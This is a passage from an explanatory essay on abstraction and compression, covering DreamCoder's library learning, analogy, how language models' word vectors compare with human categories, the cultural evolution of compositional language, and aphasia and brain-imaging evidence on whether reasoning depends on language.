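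Shorter programs are easier to find by search, but each new named routine adds one more option at every step. With ten basic instructions, there are 10¹² programs of length 12. Adding ten routines raises the number of options at each step to 20. If the program shrinks to four calls, there are only 160,000 candidates. If it shrinks only to 11, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴, roughly 200 times as many as before. A library therefore speeds up the search only if its routines are the ones the problems need.

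### A system that built its own library

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) described a system that learned such libraries. The system was given sets of small tasks, most of them specified by a few examples, such as jumbled lists of numbers paired with the same lists in order. Starting from a small set of basic operations, it repeatedly searched for programs that solved the tasks. After each search, it rewrote the successful programs in equivalent forms to expose common parts, and added a part to the library if that reduced the description length of the library and the programs together. It also trained a neural network on solved tasks and random programs built from the library, to predict which routines a new task would need. A bigger library gave the search more routines to try, but the network offset this by letting the search try the most likely ones first.

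In the list tasks, the system learned a routine for filtering a list, used it to build one that finds the largest number, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list with a program of five calls that returns the largest number, then the next largest, and so on. The search found this program in under ten minutes. Written in basic operations, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

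Learning also helped the system edit text. The share of 108 text-editing problems that it solved within ten minutes rose from 3.7% before learning to 79.6% afterwards. In another experiment, it started with arithmetic and simple list operations, and after eight cycles it had recovered 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. It built routines for vectors, then a general pattern for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

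Ellis and colleagues also tested versions of the system that stored whole solutions for reuse without looking for shared parts. The full system solved more new tasks in every domain, which is good evidence that finding common structure helped more than remembering what had worked. It also outperformed versions without library learning or without the neural network. Library depth correlated with success at solving tasks (0.79), but both grew during training, so the correlation alone doesn't show that depth caused the success.

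DreamCoder learned a separate library for each domain, and the researchers chose the starting operations, so it was far from generally intelligent. It does show that a system can build layers of abstraction in program code, without English, by minimizing description length.

Human experts seem to build up libraries too. *Atomic Units of X* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026) reviews studies in which skilled chess players remembered meaningful positions much better than novices did, but lost most of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. One estimate is that a chess master knows 50,000 or more groups of pieces. The experiments suggest that masters have learned the structure of chess positions, not that they have better memories in general.

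### Relations without the objects

DreamCoder's inverse-square pattern applies to both planets and electric charges, even though they look nothing alike. People find such common structure through analogy, and structure mapping is the best-known theory of how they do it.

Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) distinguishes attributes, which describe a single object, from relations, which connect two or more. Yellow is an attribute of the Sun, and "revolves around" is a relation between a planet and the Sun. Relations can also connect other relations, as when the Sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve. Someone who hears that a hydrogen atom is like the solar system pairs the nucleus with the Sun and the electron with a planet. They discard the attributes and try to carry over the relations, so they infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow.

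When people compare the atom to the solar system, they carry over the difference in mass between the Sun and a planet, but not the difference in temperature. Gentner argued that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. Temperature isn't part of such a system here, but mass is, because mass, force, distance and motion constrain one another. If a planet were more massive than the Sun, for example, the Sun would revolve around the planet.

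Overall similarity can't explain these choices. The analogy "three is to six as two is to four" depends only on the second number in each pair being twice the first. It is just as good with 200 and 400 in place of two and four, even though three is more similar to two than to 200.

On Gentner's account, an analogy gradually becomes an abstraction as its objects lose their particular features. To use the comparison between the atom and the solar system, a listener has to ignore the Sun's color and heat. Calling the atom a central force system, in which a lighter object revolves around a heavier one that attracts it, conveys the relations without these details. Comparing cases can help people reach such abstractions. According to Gentner's (2025) overview of the field, *Analogy*, comparison makes the common structure easier to notice, and people may then store it for later use. This structure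 is compressed, since one set of relations describes both cases. It also lets people make new guesses. If something in the familiar case is connected to the shared relations, they infer that the unfamiliar case has it too.

These guesses can be wrong. About a century ago, physicists gave up the picture of electrons circling the nucleus like planets. People also miss many useful analogies. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to argue for a course of action in a situation that matched the plot of a popular film they had seen. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when the surface resemblance was low. A person who stored a relevant case by its surface features may therefore not think of it when it would help. Experts are better at recalling cases that share only relations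 with a new problem, perhaps because they have learned abstract patterns for their field.

### Categories in people and in language models

Categories are a simpler kind of abstraction. The category "bird" keeps what robins and penguins share and drops their differences. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models group things as people do and make the same trade-off between compression and detail.

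The human data came from three 1970s psychology studies covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. People had rated how typical each item was of its category; they generally consider a robin, for example, a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers compared these ratings with vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. They used more than 40 models, with between 300 million and 72 billion weights. Most were the usual kind, which predicts the next token. Some were encoders, such as BERT, which are trained to represent text rather than continue it, and two were older systems that give each word one fixed vector.

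Shani and colleagues took each item's vector from the model's input, and from its later layers after placing the word in a short neutral sentence. They then used a standard procedure called k-means to group nearby vectors, with as many groups as there were human categories. Agreement with the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged about 0.45 for input vectors and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million weights, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models 100 times its size. The models had evidently learned much of the distinction between categories such as furniture and birds. The exact level of agreement is less certain, because a breakdown by model and study gives input vectors scores mostly below 0.15 and never above 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with the reported average of 0.45.

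The models' vectors matched human judgments of typicality only weakly. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so if a model represents birds as people do, its vector for "robin" should be closer to "bird" than its vector for "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. The older fixed vectors did better, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.44. Within a model, the layer that separated the categories best usually matched the typicality ratings less well than the input did.

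To measure the trade between compression and detail, Shani and colleagues defined a cost:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar{e}_c \rVert^2$$

X is the set of items and C is the way of grouping them. I(X;C) is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. The other term is the spread, the average squared distance between an item's vector e and the average vector of its group. Larger groups reduce the number of bits but usually increase the spread. β is the weight on the spread, and was 1 in the main comparison.

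A toy example has six items on a line, at positions 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13. Putting them all in one group takes no bits, but the spread is 25.7. Six separate groups have no spread but take 2.6 bits. Two groups of three take one bit and have a spread of 0.67, which gives the lowest sum of bits and spread, 1.67.

The groups that k-means found in the models' vectors scored as more efficient than the human categories, however many groups there were. Shani and colleagues concluded that language models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve detail for flexible reasoning.

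The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. K-means minimizes the spread within groups, which is also part of the cost function. Human categories have no positions of their own, so the calculation uses the model's vectors for them too. People did not design their categories to be compact in the vectors of BERT or Llama, so it would be surprising if those categories scored as well as the K-means groups. The cost function also adds bits to squared distances, and nothing determines their relative weight. If the toy items were ten times as far apart in the same arrangement, six separate groups would have the lowest total.

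The study is also limited to vectors for single words or short phrases, and did not examine what the models write or how they solve problems. The researchers needed access to the models' internals, so they could not include systems such as GPT-5 or Claude. They describe their measures as one approach among many and do not claim to have captured all of human abstraction.

Among 13 models, the cost did not predict scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (a correlation of −0.20). With so few models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.55 would have been statistically significant. Huang and colleagues found that models which compress text better score higher on tests. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text, whereas the cost depends on how tightly a model's vectors for related words cluster.

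### Is more compression always better?

Logic provides a clearer case of too much compression. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" using a single connective called the Sheffer stroke, written ↑, which means "not both". This shrinks the vocabulary but lengthens the formulas. "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and "A if and only if B" grows from three symbols to 23, not counting brackets. Queloz and Beckmann call this a false economy for everyday reasoning, because the extra length outweighs the saving in vocabulary. For someone studying the foundations of logic, it is still a discovery that one connective is enough. As with DreamCoder, the solution is a library, in which a logician defines the ordinary connectives once in terms of the stroke and then reuses them.

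Short descriptions can also be slow to unpack. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, although he could work out any entry by repeated addition. Storing both the table and the method takes more room than storing the method alone, but it lets him answer common questions quickly and still work out the rest.

Lossy compression also risks dropping something that turns out to matter. The Sun's color is irrelevant to its planets' orbits, but an astronomer can use it to estimate the Sun's temperature. A system that must handle tasks it has not prepared for can't know in advance which details it will need, so it has a reason to keep some that its current abstractions leave out.

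Queloz and Beckmann allow for different needs by multiplying the length of the model by a weight, λ. In the earlier weather example, using two probabilities instead of one added five bits to the model and saved 136 bits of data, so the simpler predictor has the lower total only if λ is above 27. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a physicist looking for a unifying law may have reason to set λ high, and an ethnographer studying a particular culture to set it low.

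Queloz and Beckmann also propose that people prefer simple principles partly for social reasons. We often have to decide whom to trust or learn from without seeing a long record of their work. An expert who can state a few principles can show their understanding in a short conversation and pass it on to students. A system that only has to predict accurately doesn't need to do either, and Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop "opaque understanding", with accurate predictions from a model too complicated to explain. They give large climate models and neural networks as examples. Their argument is based on what people use the concept of understanding for, not on experiments, and limited memory could also explain some of the preference for simple principles. If they are right, a mind needs principles it can state in order to teach and earn trust, but it may be able to predict well without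 them.

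## What could language add that other representations lack?

Language lets people pass on an abstraction without the data it came from. Kepler spent years extracting his laws from Brahe's records, but a student can learn each of them from a single sentence. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026) argues that passing on abstractions this way may explain both the range of human intelligence and the general abilities of language models.

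Their case rests on two properties of language. Words are compact, which makes abstract ideas easier to represent and reason about. A vocabulary also preserves abstractions that earlier speakers found useful. The English word "cousin", for example, covers eight relations, from a mother's brother's son to a father's sister's daughter. Other groupings are possible, and some languages have one word for the children of a mother's sister and another for those of a mother's brother. An English-speaking child learns the English grouping with the word. Lupyan and colleagues make a similar point about number words, which very few people could invent but children learn along with the rest of their language.

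Lupyan and colleagues see language models as evidence that a learner can acquire this stock from text. Many researchers thought that a learner had to be able to swap the parts of a thought, such as turning "Louise calls Abdel" into "Abdel calls Louise", before it could learn a language. Neural networks start without this ability and acquire it by training on text. Lupyan and colleagues argue that a large network has to learn much of the structure of the world as people describe it in order to predict the next word in everything from recipes to scientific reports.

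The most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, on nonverbal versions of the tasks. Lupyan and colleagues predict that nonlinguistic data would be enough, and usually better than language, for the kinds of intelligence found in other animals. But they expect networks trained without language to struggle with sophisticated reasoning about other minds, analogies, and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

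Fedorenko and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from brain scans. Tasks such as arithmetic don't activate the language network, the set of brain areas that respond to words and sentence structure. Lupyan and colleagues reply that skills can become specialized with practice, so two abilities that are separate in an adult's brain may have depended on each other earlier. They also say their view doesn't require people to think in words. Their reply is more convincing about learning an ability than about using it. If an adult can do arithmetic without activating the language network, language may have helped them learn arithmetic, but it is hard to see how they still need language to do it.

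### How a language becomes compact

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested whether a language can become easier to learn simply because people learn it from one another. They taught volunteers an "alien" language with a written label for each of 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colors and three movements. At first every picture had its own random label. The first volunteer studied about half of the labels and then had to supply all 27. Those answers, including the mistakes, became the language for the next volunteer, and so on through ten learners, none of whom guessed that they were part of a chain.

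In all four chains, the language became much easier to learn. Toward the end of some chains, learners reproduced all 27 labels exactly, including those they had never seen. They could do this because the languages had lost most of their words. By the tenth learner, one chain had two words left, two had four, and one had five. In one language, everything that moved horizontally was *tuge* and everything that spiraled was *poi*, while bouncing objects had a different word for each shape. This compression is lossy, so a speaker of that language couldn't ask for the red spiraling square rather than the blue one.

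Kirby and colleagues then repeated the experiment but prevented words from spreading: if a word stood for several pictures, they kept it for only one of them in the next learner's training. The languages again became easier to learn, but this time they ended with between 12 and 23 words. In one chain, labels came to consist of a part for color, a part for shape and a part for movement, with a single exception. Linguists call such a language compositional. It needs only nine parts to label 27 pictures, and 30 parts would be enough for 1,000 pictures with ten colors, ten shapes and ten movements.

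*Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) replaced the artificial removal of ambiguous words with a real need to be understood. Two people learned the same language and then took turns naming a picture so that the other could pick it out. When new pairs kept taking over the language, it became compositional. When the same pair played throughout, most labels stayed unrelated to one another, presumably because there were only 12 pictures and the pair could memorize every label.

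The volunteers already spoke compositional languages, so they might have been copying what they knew. The researchers therefore simulated learners with two known preferences, one for languages with a short description and the other, when communicating, for labels that single out the right meaning. Kirby (2017) reports in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* that these learners behaved much like the volunteers. Compositional languages appeared only when the simulation included both new learners and communication. Without communication, the learners ended up with a single word for everything, and without new learners, they ended up with a separate word for each meaning.

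Compositional language can emerge without new learners. In Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari's *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission* (2019), six groups of four people played a similar game in changing pairs, while the number of scenes they had to name grew from 8 to 23. Nobody new joined, yet similar scenes came to have similar labels. An analysis of 24 groups suggested that the main cause was having several partners. It is hard to remember dozens of unrelated labels agreed with three other people, so a group benefits from systematic labels. Compositional languages seem to require both some pressure toward compactness and a need to be understood. The kind of pressure also matters. In Carr, Smith and colleagues' *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open-Ended, Continuous World* (2017), which used an open-ended set of triangles instead of a fixed set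 of pictures, an artificial penalty on ambiguity did not produce compositional labels, while real communication led to structure within words.

These experiments support half of Lupyan and colleagues' case by showing how a vocabulary can become compact and easy to learn without anyone intending it. They don't show that a language can give its speakers abstractions they lacked, because the learners could already see the color, shape and movement that the experimenters had built into the pictures.

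### Do names make categories easier to learn?

*Finding categories through words* (Zettersten and Lupyan, 2020) suggests that names might help people learn new categories because a name can reduce several features to one. A person who has never seen the Latin alphabet might sort T-like from L-like figures by tracking the horizontal and vertical positions of two lines, while an English reader can just ask which letter each figure resembles. Similarly, "it's the red ones" is an easier guess to form and test than "it's the ones with that pinkish-purplish color".

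In the first of their seven experiments, 50 people learned to sort circles into two groups. Each circle had three colored slices. The color of one slice always indicated the right group, and the colors of the other two did so three-quarters of the time. Half the people saw colors that English speakers name consistently, such as blue and orange, and the others saw colors that people call by many different names. The researchers chose the colors using an online survey with nearly three million responses. They made sure the colors in each circle were about equally different in both conditions, so that the easily named ones would not be easier to tell apart.

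People learned the easily named categories better, by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01). A gap of that size means the average person in the better group outperforms about 84% of the other group. The remaining experiments, some with shapes instead of colors, found effects between 0.46 and 1.12.

Easily named colors may have other advantages, such as being more familiar. The last experiment, with 119 people, best controls for this because both groups saw the same tangram figures, rotated for one group to make them harder to name. Its effect was also the smallest, at 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.83). Even here, names may not fully explain the effect, since rotating a figure can also make it look less familiar.

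In *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning*, Zettersten and colleagues (2023) ran a version of the color task with 97 children aged four to six and 90 adults. The effect of nameability was 1.06 for the adults and 0.57 for the children by the end of training. Children who knew more of the difficult color words did better with the colors that are difficult to name. We would expect this if knowing the words helped them learn the categories, though children with large vocabularies may also be better learners in general.

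Words may matter more for relations than for colors, because relations are harder to notice. In *Relational language and the development of relational mapping* (2005), Loewenstein and Gentner showed preschool children a "winner" on one level of a three-level box and asked them to find the one in the same position in another box. Children who heard words for the positions did better, and they kept their advantage a few days later, when the researchers retested them without the words. In *Language Helps Children Succeed on a Classic Analogy Task* (2014), Christie and Gentner asked children to match a pair of identical objects with another identical pair rather than with a mismatched one. Children under four failed, even with some initial feedback, but succeeded more often after experience with words for the relation.

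The lasting advantage in the box task suggests that the words changed what the children noticed. The children may also have repeated the words silently, in which case language was helping them during the task. Either way, the experiments tested whether a few words improved performance in children who already had a language, so they cannot show what a child without one could learn.

### Davidson's argument

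The philosopher Donald Davidson made the much stronger claim that a creature without language has no beliefs. He was concerned with propositional thought, which is thinking that something is the case, for example that the cat is in the tree. His argument, in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982), has three steps.

Davidson argued that to have beliefs, a creature must understand that beliefs can be mistaken. Someone who expects to find a coin in their pocket and finds none is surprised, because they realize that their belief was false. This requires the concept of belief, and with it an understanding of the difference between how one takes things to be and how they are. Davidson held that creatures come to understand this difference by talking to one another about a shared world, where each can compare the other's statements with what they both see.

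Davidson discussed a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, when the cat is in a different tree. We might say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Davidson argued that having a belief about an oak requires many other beliefs about what trees are, and that nothing in the dog's behavior shows that it has them.

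Each step is open to question. A person can have a fever without the concept of a fever, and it isn't obvious why belief should be different. An animal may change its behavior when an expectation fails without thinking about its own thoughts. The oak example may show only that English sentences are a poor way to describe what a dog thinks. Davidson admitted that he could not prove the last step, although he saw no other way a creature could arrive at the idea of objective truth. If the argument worked, language would be necessary both for learning to think and for every belief afterward. As it stands, the argument gives a reason to connect language with a much narrower activity, thinking about whether one is right.

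### Why a sentence may be easier to reason with than a video

Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, bases his case on AI rather than on the concept of belief. He argues that only AI systems trained extensively on natural language reason well across many subjects, such as physics, numbers and people's aims. Neural networks have learned to play Go and recognize faces without such training, but each is good at only a narrow range of tasks.

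Rothschild's explanation is that language makes general reasoning computationally manageable. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" has 28 characters, or 224 bits at eight bits each. He estimates that a 15-second video of the theft, at video-call quality, would take about 12 million bits. The video contains much more information, such as the thief's appearance and the method of breaking the lock, but almost none of it helps to predict that the owner will be walking home. A system that starts from the video has to work out what matters before it can draw that conclusion, whereas the speaker of the sentence has already done so. There are also far fewer possible next words than possible next frames.

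The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that sentences leave out so much because people speak slowly and listeners have short attention spans. In his view, thinking doesn't need such brevity because different parts of the brain can exchange huge amounts of information quickly. Rothschild answers that extra detail makes inference harder even when sending it takes no effort, because it increases the number of possibilities. Search without subgoals gets harder for the same reason.

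He also argues that being able to express anything is not enough. A large neural network can in principle approximate almost any function, whatever data it receives, but without language it lacks a compact description of what matters.

Rothschild says a system trained without any language would prove him wrong if, for example, it could continue videos in ways that require good reasoning about causes, numbers and people's intentions, or learn new games as quickly as people do. In a May 2026 note, he grants that newer world models, which predict how situations will change, would need discussion, but he doesn't think they alter the basic argument.

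Text differs from video in content as well as format, which weakens the comparison and would also weaken the test Lupyan and colleagues propose. Text is full of explanations and conclusions that people have already reached, and few videos without speech contain anything similar. A model trained on text might therefore reason better because of the information it has read rather than the linguistic form of that information. Rothschild accepts that language models learn a language and a great deal of information about the world together, and that the information may be what transforms them. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give one network facts in sentences and another the same facts in some other form.

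Rothschild also concedes that networks can develop their own abstractions from images or games, and that people understand objects, agents and causes partly without language. Because language models have far less built-in structure than people and see far more text than anyone could read, he takes them to show only that learning from language can transform a mind, not that it transformed the human mind. He thinks language makes some kinds of inference much easier, but he does not think it is strictly necessary for higher forms of thought.

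### Would other symbols do as well?

Much of what these arguments attribute to language could also be true of other shared symbols. Numerals, maps and chemical formulas are all compact. Many people contributed to each, and anyone can learn them without repeating the original discoveries.

Transmission can also make things other than language more compact. Kirby describes an experiment in which people watched sequences of 12 colored lights and tried to repeat them, with each person's attempts becoming the next person's sequences. The sequences came to share recognizable chunks and got easier to remember, although nobody was trying to communicate. Baboons produced a similar result. They saw four lit squares on a grid and received food for touching at least three of those four, and their responses became the patterns for the next baboon. After 12 rounds, a set of 50 patterns that began as random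 consisted mostly of a few simple shapes.

The most direct way to test whether words are special is to compare them with other signs for the same categories. In *Language is not Just for Talking* (2007), Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland had people learn which "aliens" to approach and which to avoid. After each choice, all participants found out whether they had been right, and some then received a nonsense name for the alien's category. The names added no information about which aliens to approach, but people who received them learned faster. In a second experiment, learning a nonverbal association with each category didn't help.

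Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, repeated the second experiment online with adults and found that those who received names learned no faster. This leaves little firm evidence that a word works better than another sign, though one failed replication doesn't show that the original result was wrong. The effect of a name may also depend on the category. In a computational model from *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning*, a name leads the learner to expect a certain kind of category, which speeds up learning if the expectation is right and slows it down if it is wrong.

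Rothschild answers the rival explanation by arguing that other notations are too narrow. Chess notation can record any game of chess but not a broken promise, and numerals can't express why someone is late. Language is compact and can describe almost any subject. A programming language is more general, since it can state any procedure a computer can carry out, but it doesn't come with tested concepts for everyday life. Its users could add them, but the more they added, the more it would resemble a natural language. People also tend to learn numerals, maps and code from explanations in words, so they have rarely used these systems without the help of language.

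The argument supports the value of a broad, shared stock of reusable symbols. Natural language is the only such stock that human societies have developed, but the argument does not show that it is the only one possible.

Lupyan and Bergen (2016), in *How Language Programs the Mind*, separate the lasting effect of learning a language on a person's concepts from the immediate effect of words on how the person sorts things. The experiments on the immediate effect show at most that words help, because a gain in speed or accuracy doesn't show that the task is impossible without them. There is a stronger case that people need language, in practice, to acquire the range of concepts an educated adult has, because nobody lives long enough to rediscover thousands of abstractions alone. A learner with much more experience than a human lifetime provides, or with another general system of symbols to learn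 from, might not need language.

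## Can people who lose language still reason?

A stroke or other brain damage can take away a person's language, a condition called aphasia. Some people with severe aphasia can't tell who did what to whom in a simple sentence, yet solve logic puzzles as well as other people their age. This suggests that adults don't need language every time they reason. Others with aphasia reason badly, and researchers disagree about the cause.

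### Separating language from reasoning

The language network lies mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. It responds to language whether a person is listening, reading, watching sign language, speaking or writing. Its position varies somewhat from person to person, and it borders areas with other functions, so averaging across many brains can mix it up with those areas. Researchers can avoid this by locating the network in each participant separately. The participant reads sentences and lists of made-up words in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. The areas that respond more to the sentences are that person's language network. The researchers then compare those areas' responses to a reasoning task and an easier control task.

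Studying people with brain damage is a more direct way to test whether reasoning needs language than measuring brain activity. If someone reasons well after losing most of their language, their reasoning doesn't depend on what they lost. Activity in the language network during reasoning would not prove that reasoning needs language, since people might talk to themselves out of habit.

A single patient who has very little language but reasons normally can tell us more than a correlation. Suppose doctors test 100 stroke patients and find that those with the worst language also reason worst. This could be because reasoning needs language, or because reasoning depends on parts of the brain near the language areas, and a large stroke damages both. The patient with normal reasoning fits only the second explanation. The aphasia has to be severe, though, because a person with a mild form might be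 reasoning with the language that remains.

Fedorenko and colleagues point to the reverse pattern in people with schizophrenia, and in some with brain damage, who have good command of language but reason poorly. Without such cases, one could argue that language is just more fragile than reasoning, so any damage shows up in language first. Neuroscientists call it a double dissociation when each ability can fail without the other.

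### Mathematics, planning and other minds

Fedorenko and colleagues cite case studies in which people with severe aphasia solved mathematical problems, made plans, followed nonverbal instructions, and reasoned about causes. Some could also work out what another person believed, even when that belief was false. They also cite evidence that in healthy adults, the language network is largely inactive during arithmetic, demanding memory tasks, and thinking about other people's mental states. The same is true when programmers read computer code, which has its own vocabulary and grammar.

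Many kinds of difficult task, including arithmetic and keeping track of positions on a grid, instead activate the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain. Another network responds when people think about what others believe or want.

Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that every form of thought tested so far is possible without language. They accept that someone may yet find a kind of thinking that engages the language network and that people with aphasia cannot do.

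### Logic in the scanner

Logic is harder to separate from language because arguments usually come as sentences. To separate them, Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009), in *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, gave 15 volunteers two kinds of argument. One kind depended on words such as "if", "or" and "not". For example, "If both X and Z then not Y" implies "If Y then either not X or not Z". The other depended on who did what, as when "It was X that Y saw Z take" implies "Z was seen by Y taking X". The volunteers judged whether each conclusion followed and, at other times, whether the sentences were grammatical. Both tasks involve reading the same sentences, so any difference in brain activity between them should come from drawing the inference.

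Drawing inferences increased activity in the traditional language areas when the arguments were about who did what, but not when they were logical, even though the logical arguments were harder (75% correct, against 90%). The logical inferences increased activity in other areas, including one near the front of the left frontal lobe. Coetzee and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, later used brain stimulation to disrupt language without affecting logical reasoning, and vice versa.

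Monti and colleagues took the positions of the language areas from earlier studies instead of locating them in each volunteer. The comparison is also harder to interpret because judging who did what also engages areas that respond to mental effort in general. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, therefore located the language network in each of 29 adults, who then did up to three reasoning tasks.

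In one task, 17 people had to find the rule that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, 5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7, and 8, 6, 3 becomes 3, 6, 8, 6, 3. The rule is to write the list backward and then forward, using the original first number only once. The first example also fits another rule, copying the last number to the front, but that would turn 8, 6, 3 into 3, 8, 6, 3. Participants guessed an answer, learned whether they were right, and tried again with another list. After eight lists, they saw a diagram of the rule and applied it to two more. The researchers compared participants' brain activity when looking for the rule and when applying it.

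Another task used syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In an easy one, the premises are "if the block is large, it is not yellow" and "the block is large", and the conclusion is "the block is not yellow". A hard one keeps the first premise, but the second is "the block is yellow" and the conclusion is "the block is not large". The sentences are almost the same, but the hard version requires reasoning backward from the result. Half of the syllogisms used made-up words, such as "If the tep is ag". In the remaining task, people picked the odd one out of four geometric patterns. The answer was obvious in the easy version, but people had to work out a rule to find it in the hard one.

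The table shows the language network's average response, as a percentage change in the scanner's signal from a resting baseline. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if there were no true difference.

| Comparison | Response in the easier condition | Extra response in the harder condition | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences and made-up words | 0.74 | 1.55 | less than 0.0001 |
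| Finding a rule and applying it | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard and easy syllogisms | 1.94 | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard and easy patterns | −0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Kean and colleagues' conclusion that the language network is not engaged in logical reasoning is slightly too strong for the rule-finding task. The extra response of 0.26 is small, about a sixth of the response to sentences, but statistically significant. The total response while people looked for a rule was about 0.40, below the 0.74 for reading made-up words. Some participants may have described their guesses to themselves, or language may have made a small contribution to finding the rule. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

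The result for patterns doesn't rule out a small effect either. The extra response could plausibly be as high as 0.35, going by the p-value, but it is very unlikely to be close to the response to sentences.

Syllogisms produced a strong response in the language network because people had to read them. Harder deductions did not increase that response, though people were slower and made more mistakes on them. Comparing hard deductions with easy ones would miss any use of language common to both, but the network also responded about as strongly to ordinary sentences that involved no logic. If deduction had used the network heavily, on top of reading, the response to syllogisms should have been larger.

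A lack of response in one part of the brain is more convincing if the same task produces a response elsewhere. The multiple demand network responded strongly to finding rules and to the harder patterns. Harder syllogisms didn't increase its activity, but they did increase activity in a separate set of frontal and parietal areas. So logical reasoning seems to involve at least two systems, neither of which is the language network.

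### Two men with severe aphasia

Kean and colleagues also tested two men, S.A. (78) and G.S. (50), who had lost much of their language in their forties after damage to the left side of the brain. They scored at or barely above chance on several grammar tests. Both had great difficulty with sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", where grammar is the only clue to who splashed whom.

On paper versions of the rule task, S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. The men are unlikely to have guessed the answers, because they had to write out whole lists of numbers. They could also convey the rules they had found with gestures or sketches, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

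The men also took a standard test in which one picks the shape that completes a pattern. S.A. got 25 of the 30 items right and G.S. got 26. These scores are 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages, so both men did better than about 96% of their peers.

Each part of the study makes up for a weakness in the other. The scans did not show whether the small response during the rule task reflects something people need to do the task. S.A. and G.S. found the rules despite extensive damage to the areas that produce this response, so finding them doesn't seem to require a healthy language network. S.A. had about three decades to develop new ways of solving problems, but G.S. had at most five years. Either way, their methods did not rely on normal language.

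The evidence on deduction is weaker. S.A. and G.S. couldn't take the syllogism test because it consists of sentences. The pattern test requires both guessing rules and ruling out answers that break them, so it doesn't test deduction alone. Kean and colleagues say researchers still need purely deductive tasks without words, and more tasks that resemble everyday reasoning.

Two patients are enough to show that people can lose language without losing logical reasoning, but too few to show how often this happens. Kean and colleagues studied so few because aphasia this severe is rare, and people with milder forms could have used their remaining language to reason.

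### When people with aphasia reason badly

*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) studied much larger groups and found that people with aphasia often reason poorly. In one test, 81 people who had had a stroke on the left side of the brain had to work out whether to sort cards by color, shape or number. They were told only whether each choice was correct, and the rule changed without warning. People with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six rounds, compared with 4.4 for those without it. People who understood speech better tended to sort better (a correlation of 0.46).

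In another test, 60 stroke patients arranged pictures to tell a story. Those with aphasia averaged 35% of the available points, and the others averaged 61%. The two groups matched photographs of faces about equally well (81% and 84%), so aphasia had not made people worse at everything. Baldo's group had earlier found a similar result among 107 stroke patients, according to the review *Inner Speech*. Those with aphasia did worse on pattern puzzles, especially ones that required them to relate several features rather than just match shapes.

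Kean and colleagues reply that strokes often cross the boundaries between brain areas, so a stroke that damages language will often damage reasoning too. The face-matching scores don't rule this out, because face matching may depend on areas farther from the damage. The damaged area was on average more than three times as large in the patients with aphasia, but the difference in card sorting remained after Baldo and colleagues adjusted for this. However, whether damage affects reasoning can also depend on where it is. Baldo and colleagues themselves warn that language and reasoning might depend on distinct networks that overlap.

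Baldo and colleagues make a better argument when they point out that earlier case studies mostly involved people who had lost grammar but still understood many single words. Such people may still be able to talk to themselves in some form. The researchers consider people with Wernicke's aphasia, who often speak fluently but make little sense and have trouble understanding even single words, a fairer test. On the card test, none of the patients with severe comprehension problems completed more than one round, while many who had mainly lost grammar did well.

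This argument may apply to S.A. and G.S., since the impairments that Kean and colleagues emphasize are grammatical. S.A. and G.S.'s scores are strong evidence that reasoning about rules and patterns doesn't need sentence structure, and weaker evidence that it doesn't need words. The scans add to the evidence about words, because the language network responds to word meanings as well as grammar, and it responded very little when people looked for rules.

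Baldo and colleagues' data also include a possible exception, a person with Wernicke's aphasia who scored 70% on the picture-story test, higher than the average for stroke patients without aphasia. Testing someone like this thoroughly, on single words and a wider range of reasoning tasks, would be more informative than another correlational study.

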